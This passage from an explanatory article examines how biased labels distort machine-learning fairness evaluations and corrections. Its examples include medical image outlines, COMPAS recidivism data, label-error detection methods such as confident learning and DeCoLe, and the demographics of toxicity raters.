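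| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap against the altered labels | Gap against the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

Anyone who had only the altered labels would think the model had become slightly fairer, even though the real gap had tripled. When half of the labels were shrunk, the network probably still drew fairly complete outlines, which lowered its score against the altered labels. When three quarters were shrunk, it had probably learned to draw small outlines, which raised its score because they matched the altered labels better.

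Test labels can also overstate a model's accuracy when they come from a similar model. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, examined a collection of neck MRI scans in which experts had outlined the bones and discs on about 40% of the scans, and a network trained on those outlines had labelled the rest. To imitate this process, the researchers trained a similar network on expert outlines and used its predictions as a second set of test labels for 76 scans. The model they were testing scored 0.897 against the experts' outlines and 0.973 against the network's predictions. The model and the network had learned from many of the same expert outlines, so they shared many mistakes.

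The difference between age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6 when the researchers used the network's labels, but it became statistically significant because scores within each age group varied only about a quarter as much. Of 63 tests for differences between groups, none was significant against the expert labels and 11 were significant against the network's, all for age. Considering the size of a gap as well as its significance would have prevented the wrong conclusion.

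### Lesions on darker skin

Some evidence suggests that outlines of skin lesions are less reliable on darker skin. Parikh and colleagues examined 2,394 close-up photographs of lesions, each outlined by two to five people. They trained networks on some of the photographs and looked for places in the others where the networks' high-confidence predictions differed from the outlines. These suspected errors amounted to 13.9% of the lesion area on lighter skin and 27.2% on darker skin, where the outlines tended to be too small.

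The researchers caution that these are only suspected errors. The networks themselves may be less accurate on darker skin, perhaps because lesions contrast less with it, or annotators may have used a different style. Nobody knows the true edge of each lesion, so the figures cannot separate these possibilities.

Diagnoses are easier to check, because a laboratory can examine a sample of the lesion. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight models that distinguish malignant from benign lesions and found no significant differences by skin type. But only 689 of the 5,000 test images showed the two darkest skin types, and a difference in AUC had to be at least about 0.07 to be significant.

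Lotfinia and colleagues used two image collections. Biopsies confirmed the diagnoses in one of them, Diverse Dermatology Images, but it supplied only 196 of the test images. They say earlier work with that collection found differences between groups of patients. When biopsies confirm the test labels, errors in those labels are unlikely to explain an accuracy gap, although errors in the training labels still could.

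It is also unclear how much harm such training labels would do. In the relabelling experiment that Jones and Glocker describe, faulty labels for patients with darker skin did no significant harm, probably because correct labels from other patients outweighed them. Real errors may be more common than those in the experiment, or concentrated in lesions that look different on darker skin, and labels from other patients would then help less.

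### An experiment that could separate the causes

Of these gaps, researchers have measured the labels' contribution only for the one in breast MRI, and most of that gap remains when experts supply the labels. Extracting labels from reports more accurately seems to reduce the gaps in chest X-rays, but how much bias the reports themselves contain is unknown. For skin images, the evidence does not yet show whether labels cause a gap in diagnosis.

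A more decisive study would collect both routine and verified labels for the same patients, then train and test models on every combination of the two. If the accuracy gap shrinks when only the test labels are switched to verified ones, it was partly measurement error, and if it shrinks when only the training labels are switched, the model had learned from faulty labels. Any gap that remains when both sets of labels are verified must come from the images, the case mix or shortcuts, and researchers could investigate it by matching patients on age and severity. The breast MRI study reported three of the four combinations, with expert outlines as the verified labels.

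The verified labels need to come from outside the routine reading, such as a CT scan for suspected lung disease or a biopsy for a skin lesion. As with undertesting, researchers would have to choose patients at random, or they would miss the lesions that doctors wrongly considered harmless.

Such a study would need many patients. Suppose routine labels miss 10% of cases in one group and 15% in another. Researchers would need about 700 verified cases of the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray test data included only 552 Hispanic patients, with or without disease.

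## Why can a fairness test pass a model trained on biased labels?

Developers usually test a model against labels from the same doctors, records or software that produced the training labels. If the labels miss many of one group's cases, a model that misses them too will appear accurate. Parikh and colleagues found one form of this problem, a "biased ruler", in tumour outlines. Stanley and colleagues found another when biased validation labels gave them a badly placed cut-off.

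Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in group B have a disease, but the labels record only 120 of them. A model trained on labels like these might produce the following results.

| Group B | Scored against the labels | Scored against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120 | 200 |
| Cases the model flags | 108 | 116 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 58% |
| Non-cases | 880 | 800 |
| Non-cases the model flags | 22 | 14 |
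| False positive rate | 2.5% | 1.75% |

The model flags the same 130 patients in both columns. Suppose that group A's labels are correct, and that the model flags 90% of the sick patients and 2.5% of the healthy ones there. A test that compares error rates using the recorded labels will find no difference between the groups, although the model misses 10% of the sick patients in A and 42% of those in B.

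Many common fairness tests either compare error rates across groups or check whether a risk score means the same thing in each group. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that both kinds of test treat the evaluation labels as true. It adds that researchers often acknowledge their labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

### Equal calibration on the wrong labels

A model is equally calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the event, whichever group they belong to. The score doesn't have to equal that chance. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that ordinary training tends to produce equal calibration when the model is flexible enough, the training set is large enough, and the group can be predicted from the input. Passing this test on the training labels is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

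With biased labels, it can even be evidence of unfairness. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove that a model which is equally calibrated on biased labels will, with rare exceptions, be unequally calibrated on the true ones. For a yes-or-no label, the reasoning needs only the earlier formula for the learned risk. Take the people in group $g$ who have a particular score. Let $r_g$ be the share of them who are truly sick, $q_g$ the share with a positive label, and $m_g$ and $f_g$ the group's rates of missed cases and false positive labels. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

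$$r_g = \frac{q_g - f_g}{1 - m_g - f_g}$$

Equal calibration on the labels means that $q_g$ is the same in both groups. But if the labels have different error rates in the two groups, the same $q_g$ gives a different $r_g$ in each. Suppose the labels contain no false positives and miss 10% of cases in A and 40% in B. At a score where 36% of patients in each group have a positive label, 40% of patients in A and 60% of patients in B are sick.

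The exceptions arise when the two kinds of label error cancel. If A's labels are correct, while B's mark 20% of true positives as negative and 20% of true negatives as positive, the groups' true rates match at the score where half of the labels are positive. Two groups with different error rates can match at only one score, so a model that gives a range of scores will have a gap at the others. If the error rates are the same in every group, equal calibration on the labels carries over to the truth.

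The theorem assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true condition and the group, and that the labels carry some information about the condition. The two-sign disease breaks the first assumption because the labels miss exactly the patients with the unofficial sign. A gap still appears between the groups. Among patients the model gives a risk of zero, 1.1% of those in A and 5.3% of those in B have the disease.

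### Training against the hidden gap

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to shrink the gap, by adding a penalty to whatever the model already minimises in training. If a model is equally calibrated on the truth, then once you know a person's score, learning their group tells you nothing more about their true condition $Y$. The penalty measures how much the group $G$ still adds when the score $s$ is known:

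$$H(Y \mid s) - H(Y \mid s, G)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $Y$. During training, two small extra models estimate the true label, one from the score alone and the other from the score and the group. The penalty is how much better the second model does. Nobody observes $Y$, so the method uses each group's error rates to work back from the recorded labels. For a yes-or-no label, the average calibration gap is at most about 0.71 times the square root of the penalty, so reducing the penalty towards zero forces the gap towards zero too.

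The researchers combined the penalty with seven standard training objectives and tested it on eight datasets. Their main result is that it reduced the gap by up to 7.2%. They appear to mean percentage points, because the gap fell from 0.100 to 0.028 on US census income data, a reduction of almost three quarters. The model's AUC on that task rose from 0.54 to 0.88.

The conditions were favourable, though. The researchers had flipped 75% of the women's labels, given the method the exact error rates and used clean labels to choose its settings. When they instead switched 75% of the women's positive labels to negative, the penalty reduced the gap from 0.029 to 0.016 for a model with the most common training objective. A model can also have a small gap and still predict poorly. On data about who passes the US bar exam, the model with the smallest gap in the one-sided test had an AUC of 0.26, much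 worse than guessing.

Four of the datasets had real label errors rather than simulated ones. In three of them, the gap was below 0.01 with the common objective and no penalty, so there was almost nothing to reduce. One of these three compared colour pictures with greyscale ones rather than groups of people. In the fourth, which concerns 856 school students, the penalty reduced the gap from 0.050 to 0.047, a change far smaller than the variation between runs. The theorem is sound, but whether the penalty helps with real biased labels is still an open question. The penalty also requires error rates that developers seldom know.

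### Two sets of labels for the same defendants

Artificial errors may not resemble real ones, so a dataset with two real sets of labels is useful. COMPAS is commercial software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica published data on its use in Broward County, Florida. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the data include the software's scores and any jail booking for a new offence within two years.

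Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen (2025), in *Medicine After Death*, used COMPAS to study what happens to fairness tools when labels are biased. They describe one of its two sets of labels as highly biased and the other as a well-accepted proxy for the underlying effect. The biased set seems to be the scores, since they record a program's opinion of a defendant, and the proxy seems to be the jail bookings, since they record something that happened later.

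The biased labels led to a wrong diagnosis of the model's unfairness, and then to a wrong repair. A model might reproduce the software's scores equally well for Black and white defendants but predict the bookings less accurately for one group. A repair that equalises errors against the scores would not necessarily equalise them against the bookings.

The researchers also used explanation tools, which estimate how much each input (such as age or the number of earlier offences) contributes to a model's predictions. The important inputs differed depending on the labels used to train the model. The explanations may have been correct for both models, but a user who doesn't know about the bias could mistake an input that predicts the biased label for a cause of reoffending. Akintande and colleagues compare using such tools on biased labels to giving medicine after death, because it treats symptoms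 but not their cause.

Even the better labels in this study are flawed. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the COMPAS data an imperfect proxy for offending. Because the study compares a worse proxy with a better one, it can show that a fairness finding can depend on the choice of label, but not how unfair a model is.

### Which repairs appear to work

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, worked around the lack of clean labels by starting from data they were willing to treat as fair. They chose records of school and university students in which men and women passed at similar rates, then introduced bias themselves. Men were the disadvantaged group because they passed slightly less often. For label bias, they lowered the men's marks before working out who had passed. For selection bias, they left the marks unchanged and removed students, such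 as men with low marks, or men who had passed and women who had failed.

They trained models on the biased data, with and without eight methods for making models fairer, and tested them on both the biased and the original data. The table summarises how five of the methods performed on the original data.

| Method | What it does | With label bias | With selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights the training examples so that both groups have the same pass rate | Mostly helps | Very effective |
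| Massaging | Changes borderline training labels until the pass rates match | Helps moderately | Creates unfairness in the opposite direction |
| Blinding | Deletes the column that records sex | Usually helps, but costs accuracy if most students have biased labels | Among the best |
| Equalising predicted pass rates | Changes the model's least certain predictions | Best when bias is moderate or high | Often adds unfairness |
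| Equalising error rates | Changes predictions to equalise errors against the recorded labels | Often fails, especially when bias is low | Mixed, and any gain usually costs accuracy |

A method works when it reverses the bias that affected the data. Changing labels can undo label bias, but selection bias leaves the remaining labels correct, so changing them introduces new errors. Blinding did well partly because sex made almost no difference to the original results. It would do less well if other columns revealed a student's sex.

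Testing against biased labels could almost reverse the ranking of the methods. In data from a science and technology course with label bias, equalising predicted pass rates was one of the two best methods when tested against the original labels, but looked poor against the biased ones. Massaging, blinding and equalising error rates looked good against the biased labels but lost a great deal of accuracy against the original ones. A model that has corrected the bias disagrees with the biased labels, so the test counts some of its correct predictions as errors.

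Label bias in the test set distorted some measures, but not the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to pass. That difference depends only on the predictions, so it was the same on both test sets. Selection bias distorted all five measures the researchers used, though generally by less.

Legast and colleagues found no conflict between fairness and accuracy on the fair test set, where several methods improved both. The apparent conflict, which many researchers believe is unavoidable, comes from measuring accuracy against biased labels, because a model then scores higher by copying the bias.

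I think this is right when faulty data are the only reason the groups differ, but the experiment assumes that condition. The original pass rates of men and women differed by at most six percentage points. When groups really do differ, as older and younger people do in their rates of Alzheimer's disease, forcing a model to flag both groups equally often would make it less accurate even with perfect labels.

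Developers can sometimes check whether the assumption of equal rates between groups is plausible. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which datasets label bias alone could have produced if the true rates were equal. In its examples, this is improbable for one dataset and possible for another. Even where it is possible, the true rates may have differed.

### What a test on biased labels can still show

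An evaluator who knows how the labels are wrong can still trust some results. Suppose the labels for group B still miss 80 of 200 real cases, but at random, and the model flags 90% of all 200. The 120 recorded cases are then a random sample of the real ones, so the true positive rate measured on them will also be about 90%.

The false positive rate calculated from these labels will be wrong. If the model flags 72 of the 80 unrecorded cases and 16 of the 800 healthy patients, its actual false positive rate is 2%, but the calculated rate is 10% (88 of 880) because the unrecorded cases are labelled healthy. An evaluator who trusted the 10% figure might raise the cut-off for group B and cause the model to miss more disease.

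Knowing only the direction of the bias can also be enough. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) reanalysed COMPAS on the assumption that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested. To keep the mathematics simple, they also assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were complete. They say that dropping the last of these assumptions does not change the results qualitatively.

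ProPublica had found that the software's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, while its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it failed to flag, was higher for white defendants. For white defendants, the false positive rate was 23% and the false negative rate was 48%. Counting the hidden reoffenders would lower the false negative rate only if the software flagged more than 52% of them, and would raise the false positive rate only if it flagged fewer than 23% of them. Both can't be true, so at least one of the two racial gaps must be larger than it looked, however many hidden reoffenders there were.

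A common defence of the software is that the gaps merely reflect a higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants. The two groups' reoffending rates would be equal if another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. Fogliato and colleagues found that the gaps would then be wider under most assumptions about who these hidden reoffenders were.

The argument depends on evidence about the direction of the label bias, which varies by offence. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests.

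Label bias can overturn a finding about calibration. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Suppose such a tool estimates a 40% risk of reoffending for a group of white offenders, and police rearrest 36% of them. If one reoffender in ten escapes arrest, 40% actually reoffended and the tool's estimate was correct. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend calculating how much label bias would overturn a finding, and their results on the COMPAS and Pennsylvania data suggest that a small amount can be enough.

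## Can biased labels be found and corrected without knowing the truth?

Surveys of drug use gave researchers outside evidence about which way arrest records were wrong. Developers who have only the labels cannot determine even the direction of the error, because doctors under-diagnosing a group can produce exactly the same data as the group being healthier.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. Doctors correctly label 100 patients in A as sick. They label 60 patients in B as sick. The records also show who has a certain symptom.

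| Patients in group B | Number | Labelled sick | Really sick if B is healthier | Really sick if doctors miss 40% of B's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the symptom | 200 | 48 | 48 | 80 |
| Without the symptom | 800 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

Both explanations fit the records perfectly. Recording more symptoms would not help if doctors miss 40% of cases whatever the symptoms, because every count of patients with a positive label shrinks by the same proportion. In the earlier notation, the labels determine only the product $q = (1-m)\,r$, and many combinations of a miss rate $m$ and a true risk $r$ give the same $q$. Since 24% of patients with the symptom have a positive label and their true risk can't exceed 100%, $m$ can't exceed 76%, a limit that both explanations satisfy.

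Any method of correcting the labels therefore has to add an assumption.

### Reweighting towards an assumed fair world

One option is to assume what fair labels would look like. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness rule, such as equal rates of positive labels in every group. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their amount of bias allows. For the equal-rates rule, it follows that the true odds of a positive label are the recorded odds times a constant for the group:

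$$\frac{r}{1-r} = c_g \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Developers can apply this correction by weighting the training examples. They train a model and check whether it makes positive predictions for one group less often than average. If so, they increase the weight of that group's positive examples, reduce the weight of its negative ones and train again, repeating until the rates match. The labels stay the same, which Jiang and Nachum consider an advantage because a court might regard changing them as training on falsified data.

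For group B, a constant of about 1.97 brings the total up to 100. The corrected model then predicts 77 sick patients with the symptom and 23 without it. That is close to the truth (80 and 20) if doctors missed 40% of cases, but if group B is healthier, the correction has added 40 false cases.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets, where it usually produced smaller gaps between groups than the methods it was compared with. On data about crime in US communities, equalising the rates of positive predictions across groups raised the error rate from 12% to 30%. Some of those errors could be corrections of biased labels, but the researchers had only the recorded labels to test against.

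The researchers did have true labels in an experiment with handwritten digits. After they changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2", an ordinary model got 88.2% of the test digits right. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, compared with 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. But the researchers had set the method to predict "2" about 10% of the time, which is how often it really occurs. The equivalent number for group B is its true rate of disease, which the developers don't know.

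### Requiring equal true positive rates

Developers can also add a fairness constraint, a condition that the model must meet on the training data. This usually lowers accuracy, but *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that it can improve accuracy when the labels are biased.

One model of biased labelling assumes that group A's labels are correct and that each positive label in group B has the same chance $m$ of being switched to negative. It also assumes that the best possible classifier flags the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate $\eta$ in both, with the errors spread evenly. Together, these assumptions imply that the condition is equally common in both groups.

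If $m$ is large, ordinary training can do best on the recorded labels by flagging nobody in B. Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal true positive rates prevents this and recovers the best model, given unlimited data and one further condition. If $s$ is B's share of the population, the condition is

$$(1-s)(1-2\eta) + s\,[(1-\eta)(1-2m) - \eta] > 0$$

It holds for any $m$ below 1 if B makes up at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter.

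In the proof, the best model satisfies the constraint because the labels miss B's cases at random, which leaves the model's true positive rate the same on the recorded labels as on the true ones. A model that flags nobody in B can satisfy the constraint only by flagging nobody in A either. That causes many errors on A's correct labels, so that model won't be selected in training if A is large enough.

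Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates. It fails here because the switched cases count as negatives. Suppose each group has 100 sick patients among 1,000, and 40 of those in B are labeled healthy. A perfect model flags all 100 in each group, so its measured false positive rate is zero in A and 40 out of 940, or 4.3%, in B. Because these rates differ, the constraint rules out the perfect model.

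Blum and Stangl also reject a constraint that makes the model flag the same share of each group, but their counterexample involves examples missing from the data. When labels are switched but no examples are missing, the best model satisfies this constraint by assumption. That fits the experiment with students' marks, in which equalising predicted pass rates worked well against label bias.

Simple reweighting can fail when a group has both missing people and wrong labels. Suppose groups A and B each have 300 positives and 900 negatives. If two thirds of B's negatives never enter the data and half of its positives are labeled negative, 150 of the remaining 600 people have a positive label. That is 25%, the same share as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. A perfect model would then disagree with 150 of B's labels, as many as a model that flags nobody in B, so training can't separate the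 two. Requiring equal true positive rates still works, under a similar condition.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often each group's labels are wrong, they don't need to assume that the groups are equally ill. Wang and colleagues use the error rates to change the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction that training tries to minimise. Let $\ell_+$ be the penalty a prediction would receive if the true label were positive, and $\ell_-$ the penalty if it were negative. With $m$ and $f$ as the group's rates of missed cases and false positive labels, the corrected penalties are

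$$\tilde\ell_{+} = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell_+ - m\,\ell_-}{1-m-f}, \qquad \tilde\ell_{-} = \frac{(1-m)\,\ell_- - f\,\ell_+}{1-m-f}$$

On average, these equal the penalties that the true labels would have given.

In the earlier example of 100 patients with a true risk of 0.7, training favored a model that flags nobody (42 mistakes against the labels) over one that flags everyone (58). With $m = 0.4$ and $f = 0$, flagging a patient now scores $-0.67$ if the label is positive and 1 if it is negative. The model that flags everyone now totals 30 and the one that flags nobody totals 70, which are their true numbers of mistakes.

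Wang and colleagues warn against imposing a fairness constraint without such a correction. In US census data on income, they switched a random 30% of women's labels and left men's unchanged, then required equal true positive rates between men and women. Accuracy fell from 80% to 73% for men and from 92% to 88% for women. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

This is consistent with Blum and Stangl, because here the errors ran in both directions. Suppose half of each group are real cases. After the switching, only 70% of women labelled positive are real cases, so a perfect model's measured true positive rate would be 70% for women and 100% for men. The constraint rules that model out, but a model that flags nearly everybody satisfies it. So whether the constraint helps or harms depends on the kind of labelling error.

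Wang and colleagues also correct the constraint, but this correction is less reliable than their correction of the loss. Their formula sets the actual true positive rate equal to $(1-m)$ times the measured one plus $m$ times the measured false positive rate. This holds only if the model cannot distinguish real cases from other people with the same recorded label. In the earlier example, where labels missed 80 of 200 cases at random, the model's measured true and false positive rates were 90% and 10%, so the formula gives 58%, but the actual true positive rate was 90%.

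The researchers tested the full method on five datasets after adding label errors. On the census data, the largest gap in error rates between men and women fell from 8.4 percentage points to 1.5, and accuracy rose from 76% to 81%. When they estimated the label error rates instead of using the real ones, the gap shrank by about as much, but accuracy did not improve. On German credit data, which covers only 1,000 people, the gap rose from 2.7 points to 11.8.

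Correcting labels that need no correction also does harm, at least when measured against the recorded labels. On the unaltered census data, the method with estimated error rates reduced accuracy from 84% to 77% and widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

### Labels that a model contradicts

Wang and colleagues estimated the error rates with confident learning, a method for finding labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. Developers split the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no prediction depends on the example's own label. They then average the predicted probability of a positive label across the examples labeled positive. Any example labeled negative whose predicted probability is at least that average is a suspected error. The same procedure in reverse finds suspicious positive labels.

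Ordinary confident learning uses the same thresholds for all groups. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) presents a method called DeCoLe, which trains a separate model and sets separate thresholds for each group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sick people, whose records clearly distinguish them from healthy people, and the labels miss 10 of them in A and 40 in B. A model that can tell the groups apart will give sick patients a 0.9 probability of being labelled sick in A and 0.6 in B. Confident learning uses the average probability among everyone labelled sick, 0.78, as the threshold for both groups, so it finds the 10 errors in A and none of the 40 in B. DeCoLe uses separate thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6 and finds all 50.

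Li and colleagues prove that DeCoLe finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones under two main assumptions. First, fewer than half of each group's real cases, and fewer than half of its non-cases, are mislabeled. Second, the predictions separate real cases from non-cases, which in the simplest version of the theorem means that everyone in a group with the same true label gets the same prediction.

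The data in the table at the start of this section violate the second assumption, because the symptom is only a rough guide to the disease. DeCoLe would flag 164 labels in group B: those of the 152 patients with the symptom who are labelled healthy, and the 12 without it who are labelled sick. If B is healthier, all 164 flags are wrong. If doctors missed 40% of cases, 32 of the flags are right, and DeCoLe fails to flag another 8 missed patients.

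Real data may be less difficult than this example. Li and colleagues tested DeCoLe on hate-speech posts that had both ordinary labels and better ones to check against. DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels than other methods did, and no group was worse off. They note that few datasets allow such a test, since it requires two sets of labels and a record of each group. They intend the flags to show people which labels to check, so a mistaken flag mainly wastes a reviewer's time.

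### Finding biased outlines in images

Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to outlines in images, where each pixel has its own label. They count the pixels where a confident prediction contradicts the outline. Let $E$ be the number of pixels that the outline wrongly includes, according to the network, and $D$ the number that it wrongly leaves out. If $U$ is the area covered by the outline, the network's prediction or both, then

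$$\text{error rate} = \frac{E + D}{U}, \qquad \text{direction} = \frac{E - D}{U}$$

If a network confidently marks 100 pixels as a face and the outline covers only 80 of them, the error rate is 20% and the direction is −20%. A negative direction means the outline is too small.

The main test used the face photographs described earlier. When half of the women's outlines were too small, the suspected error rate was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men, and the direction for women was −6.1%. The method found the affected group and the kind of error without seeing a correct outline.

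It can also raise false alarms. The researchers tinted half of a set of microscope images of cells to create a second group. Before they introduced any label bias, the suspected error rate was 10.2% for tinted images and 7.6% for the others. These rates hardly changed when they gave the tinted images outlines that were about 4% too large.

### Borrowing the cleaner group's style

To correct the outlines, Parikh and colleagues assume that people drew them differently for each group but that one group's outlines are trustworthy. Their network processes every image the same way, then rescales and shifts its internal features using settings specific to the group. During training, these settings absorb the difference in drawing style. To make predictions, the network uses the trusted group's settings for everybody.

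The table gives results for the face photographs, measured against the original outlines. Overlap is the area two outlines share as a percentage of the total area they cover together, and the gap is the difference between men and women in percentage points.

| Method | Overlap, half of women's outlines shrunk | Gap | Overlap, all shrunk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93.1% | 5.5 | 82.5% | 21.0 |
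| Men's settings for everybody | 96.8% | 0.5 | 89.0% | 8.9 |
| Automatic choice of trusted group | 93.7% | 4.2 | 85.3% | 16.1 |

Eight standard methods for improving fairness or handling noisy labels left the gap at 5.5 to 6.7 points when half the outlines were too small. But on the cell images, some of them did as well as the new method.

The correction depends on choosing the right group. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, using the women's settings for everybody gave an overlap of 88.5%, worse than no correction. The automatic version uses the settings of the group whose outlines the network learns more easily at first. It chose correctly whenever one group had cleaner labels, but a group's images can also be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to its labels.

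Developers without correct outlines would have trouble seeing that the correction worked. It cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, but the gap measured against the altered outlines rose from 11.5 to 12.0.

### When the model has learned the bias

Confident learning works only if the model disagrees with the wrong labels. As the errors become more consistent, the model learns them and the disagreement disappears. Parikh and colleagues' results for the face photographs show this. The last column gives the error rate they found by comparing the same network's predictions with the original outlines, which developers would not normally have.

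| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Suspected error rate, all photographs | Error rate against the original outlines, women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 18.4% |

When every woman's labeled outline was too small, the network drew small outlines too, so the suspected error rate was almost as low as when none was.

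The two-sign disease is another example. The model gives every patient with the unofficial sign a risk of zero, so confident learning flags nobody. DeCoLe would not help, because the labels miss every case of the disease among these patients.

Comparing groups can also fail when both have many wrong labels. Parikh and colleagues simulated four annotators with different styles, who altered 85% of the women's outlines and 65% of the men's. The suspected error rates for women and men were almost equal, although the network's true gap between them was 8.9 points. Using the men's settings for everybody reduced the gap only to 7.0 points, because most of the men's outlines were wrong too.

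### Checking a sample, or changing the target

The labels alone cannot show whether doctors missed cases in group B or B is healthier, but a small amount of outside evidence can. In the example at the start of this section, 940 people in group B are labelled healthy. If doctors missed 40% of B's cases, 40 of these people are sick. A reliable test given to 100 of the 940, chosen at random, would then find at least one missed case about 99% of the time. If B is healthier, the test would find none.

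Measuring the miss rate, $m$, takes more work and requires a test that is independent of the original diagnosis. In a larger population with the same proportions, 1,000 tests would usually give an estimate of $m$ between about 32% and 46%. Developers could then use the measured rate in the corrected loss instead of a guess.

There is little evidence on how many verified labels are enough to repair a model. Parikh and colleagues made one relevant comparison, in a smaller version of the face experiment that used 8,000 training photographs and shrank half of the women's outlines.

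| Training | Overlap with the original outlines | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs, no correction | 89.9% | 10.7 |
| Men's settings for everybody | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| Men's photographs only | 96.2% | 1.3 |
| Further training on verified outlines | 96.5% | 0.5 |

The verified set was small, with 200 photographs according to the results table or 1,000 according to the text. Either way, it worked better than the more elaborate correction. The researchers ran each method only once, but the differences are large.

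Leaving out the women's photographs worked almost as well, presumably because men's and women's faces are similar enough that a network trained on one can outline the other. This would be riskier for a disease that looks different in the two groups. Verifying labels with 200 biopsies would also cost far more than redrawing 200 faces, and would carry some risk for the patients.

Changing the target can be cheaper if a better measure is already in the records. For example, the hospital that used costs as a label for health need already had diagnoses in its records. Li and colleagues point out that a better measure often doesn't exist or costs more to collect. A new target can also be biased, as patients' reports of knee pain might be if used to measure joint damage.

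## How much do toxicity ratings depend on who the rater is?

No test can show whether a comment is toxic the way a biopsy can show whether a skin lesion is malignant. So developers use raters' judgements to train software that removes posts from social media and to check whether chatbots give unsafe answers.

Datasets often include little information about the people who supplied the labels. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 hate-speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 78 had no information about the raters' demographics. Age and gender were each available for 33 datasets, nationality or location for 18, and political leanings for only 3. Where information exists, the raters are typically Americans recruited through crowdworking websites. Hu and Collier (2024) compared ten datasets of subjective judgements in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, and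 all or most of the raters in seven of them came from the US or Canada. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, cite research showing that datasets disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated people.

### Members and outsiders

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 people in the US to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups. A language model had written the posts, and another had added surrounding comments to 4,302 of them. Each post received six ratings from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), three from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders. The researchers counted a score above 3 as toxic.

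Members and outsiders gave different labels to 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it missed harm when outsiders overlook insults that members notice, and amplified harm when outsiders see harm in a post that members consider benign. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, but outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were roughly balanced.

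Judged against group members' own ratings, outsiders' labels have too many false negatives for posts about Asian people and too many false positives for posts about Black people or women. Marking more posts as toxic would improve the labels for the first group but make them worse for the other two. A moderation system trained on the outsiders' labels would tend to leave up posts that Asian people find toxic and remove posts about women that women find acceptable.

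The 27.5% figure overstates the effect of membership, because panels of three often disagree by chance. If 60% of people in every group would call a post toxic, two randomly drawn panels of three would reach different majority verdicts on it 46% of the time. Agreement between raters in this dataset, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A rough calculation from those values suggests that two panels drawn from the same pool would disagree on a fifth to a quarter of the posts. The direction of the differences is better evidence that membership matters, since chance is unlikely to make outsiders consistently more lenient about one group and stricter about another.

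The wording of the question may have contributed, because raters had to say whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, and outsiders had to guess at that group's reactions. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about some groups and overestimate the harm to those groups.

Earlier research points the other way for LGBTQ+ people. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared how specialised pools of African American and LGBTQ raters judged real online comments. LGBTQ raters tended to find attacks on their own group more toxic than other raters did, according to Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. Both results could be right if group members are stricter than outsiders about attacks but more relaxed about other remarks.

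Suvarna and colleagues also trained a model on each set of labels and measured how often it agreed with members' labels on 669 test posts. It agreed on 75.2% of posts after training on members' labels, 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels and 74.9% after training on a majority vote of both. They conclude that members' labels are the more reliable signal, but the test favours members' labels by treating them as correct. The advantage over the majority vote is also about two posts.

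### Disagreement inside a community

Recruiting members of the targeted group works best if they agree with one another. Chance and colleagues tested this with reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group have adopted as signs of solidarity or pride. They asked 21 raters from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities to each judge 100 online texts containing a slur that the rater's own community has reclaimed.

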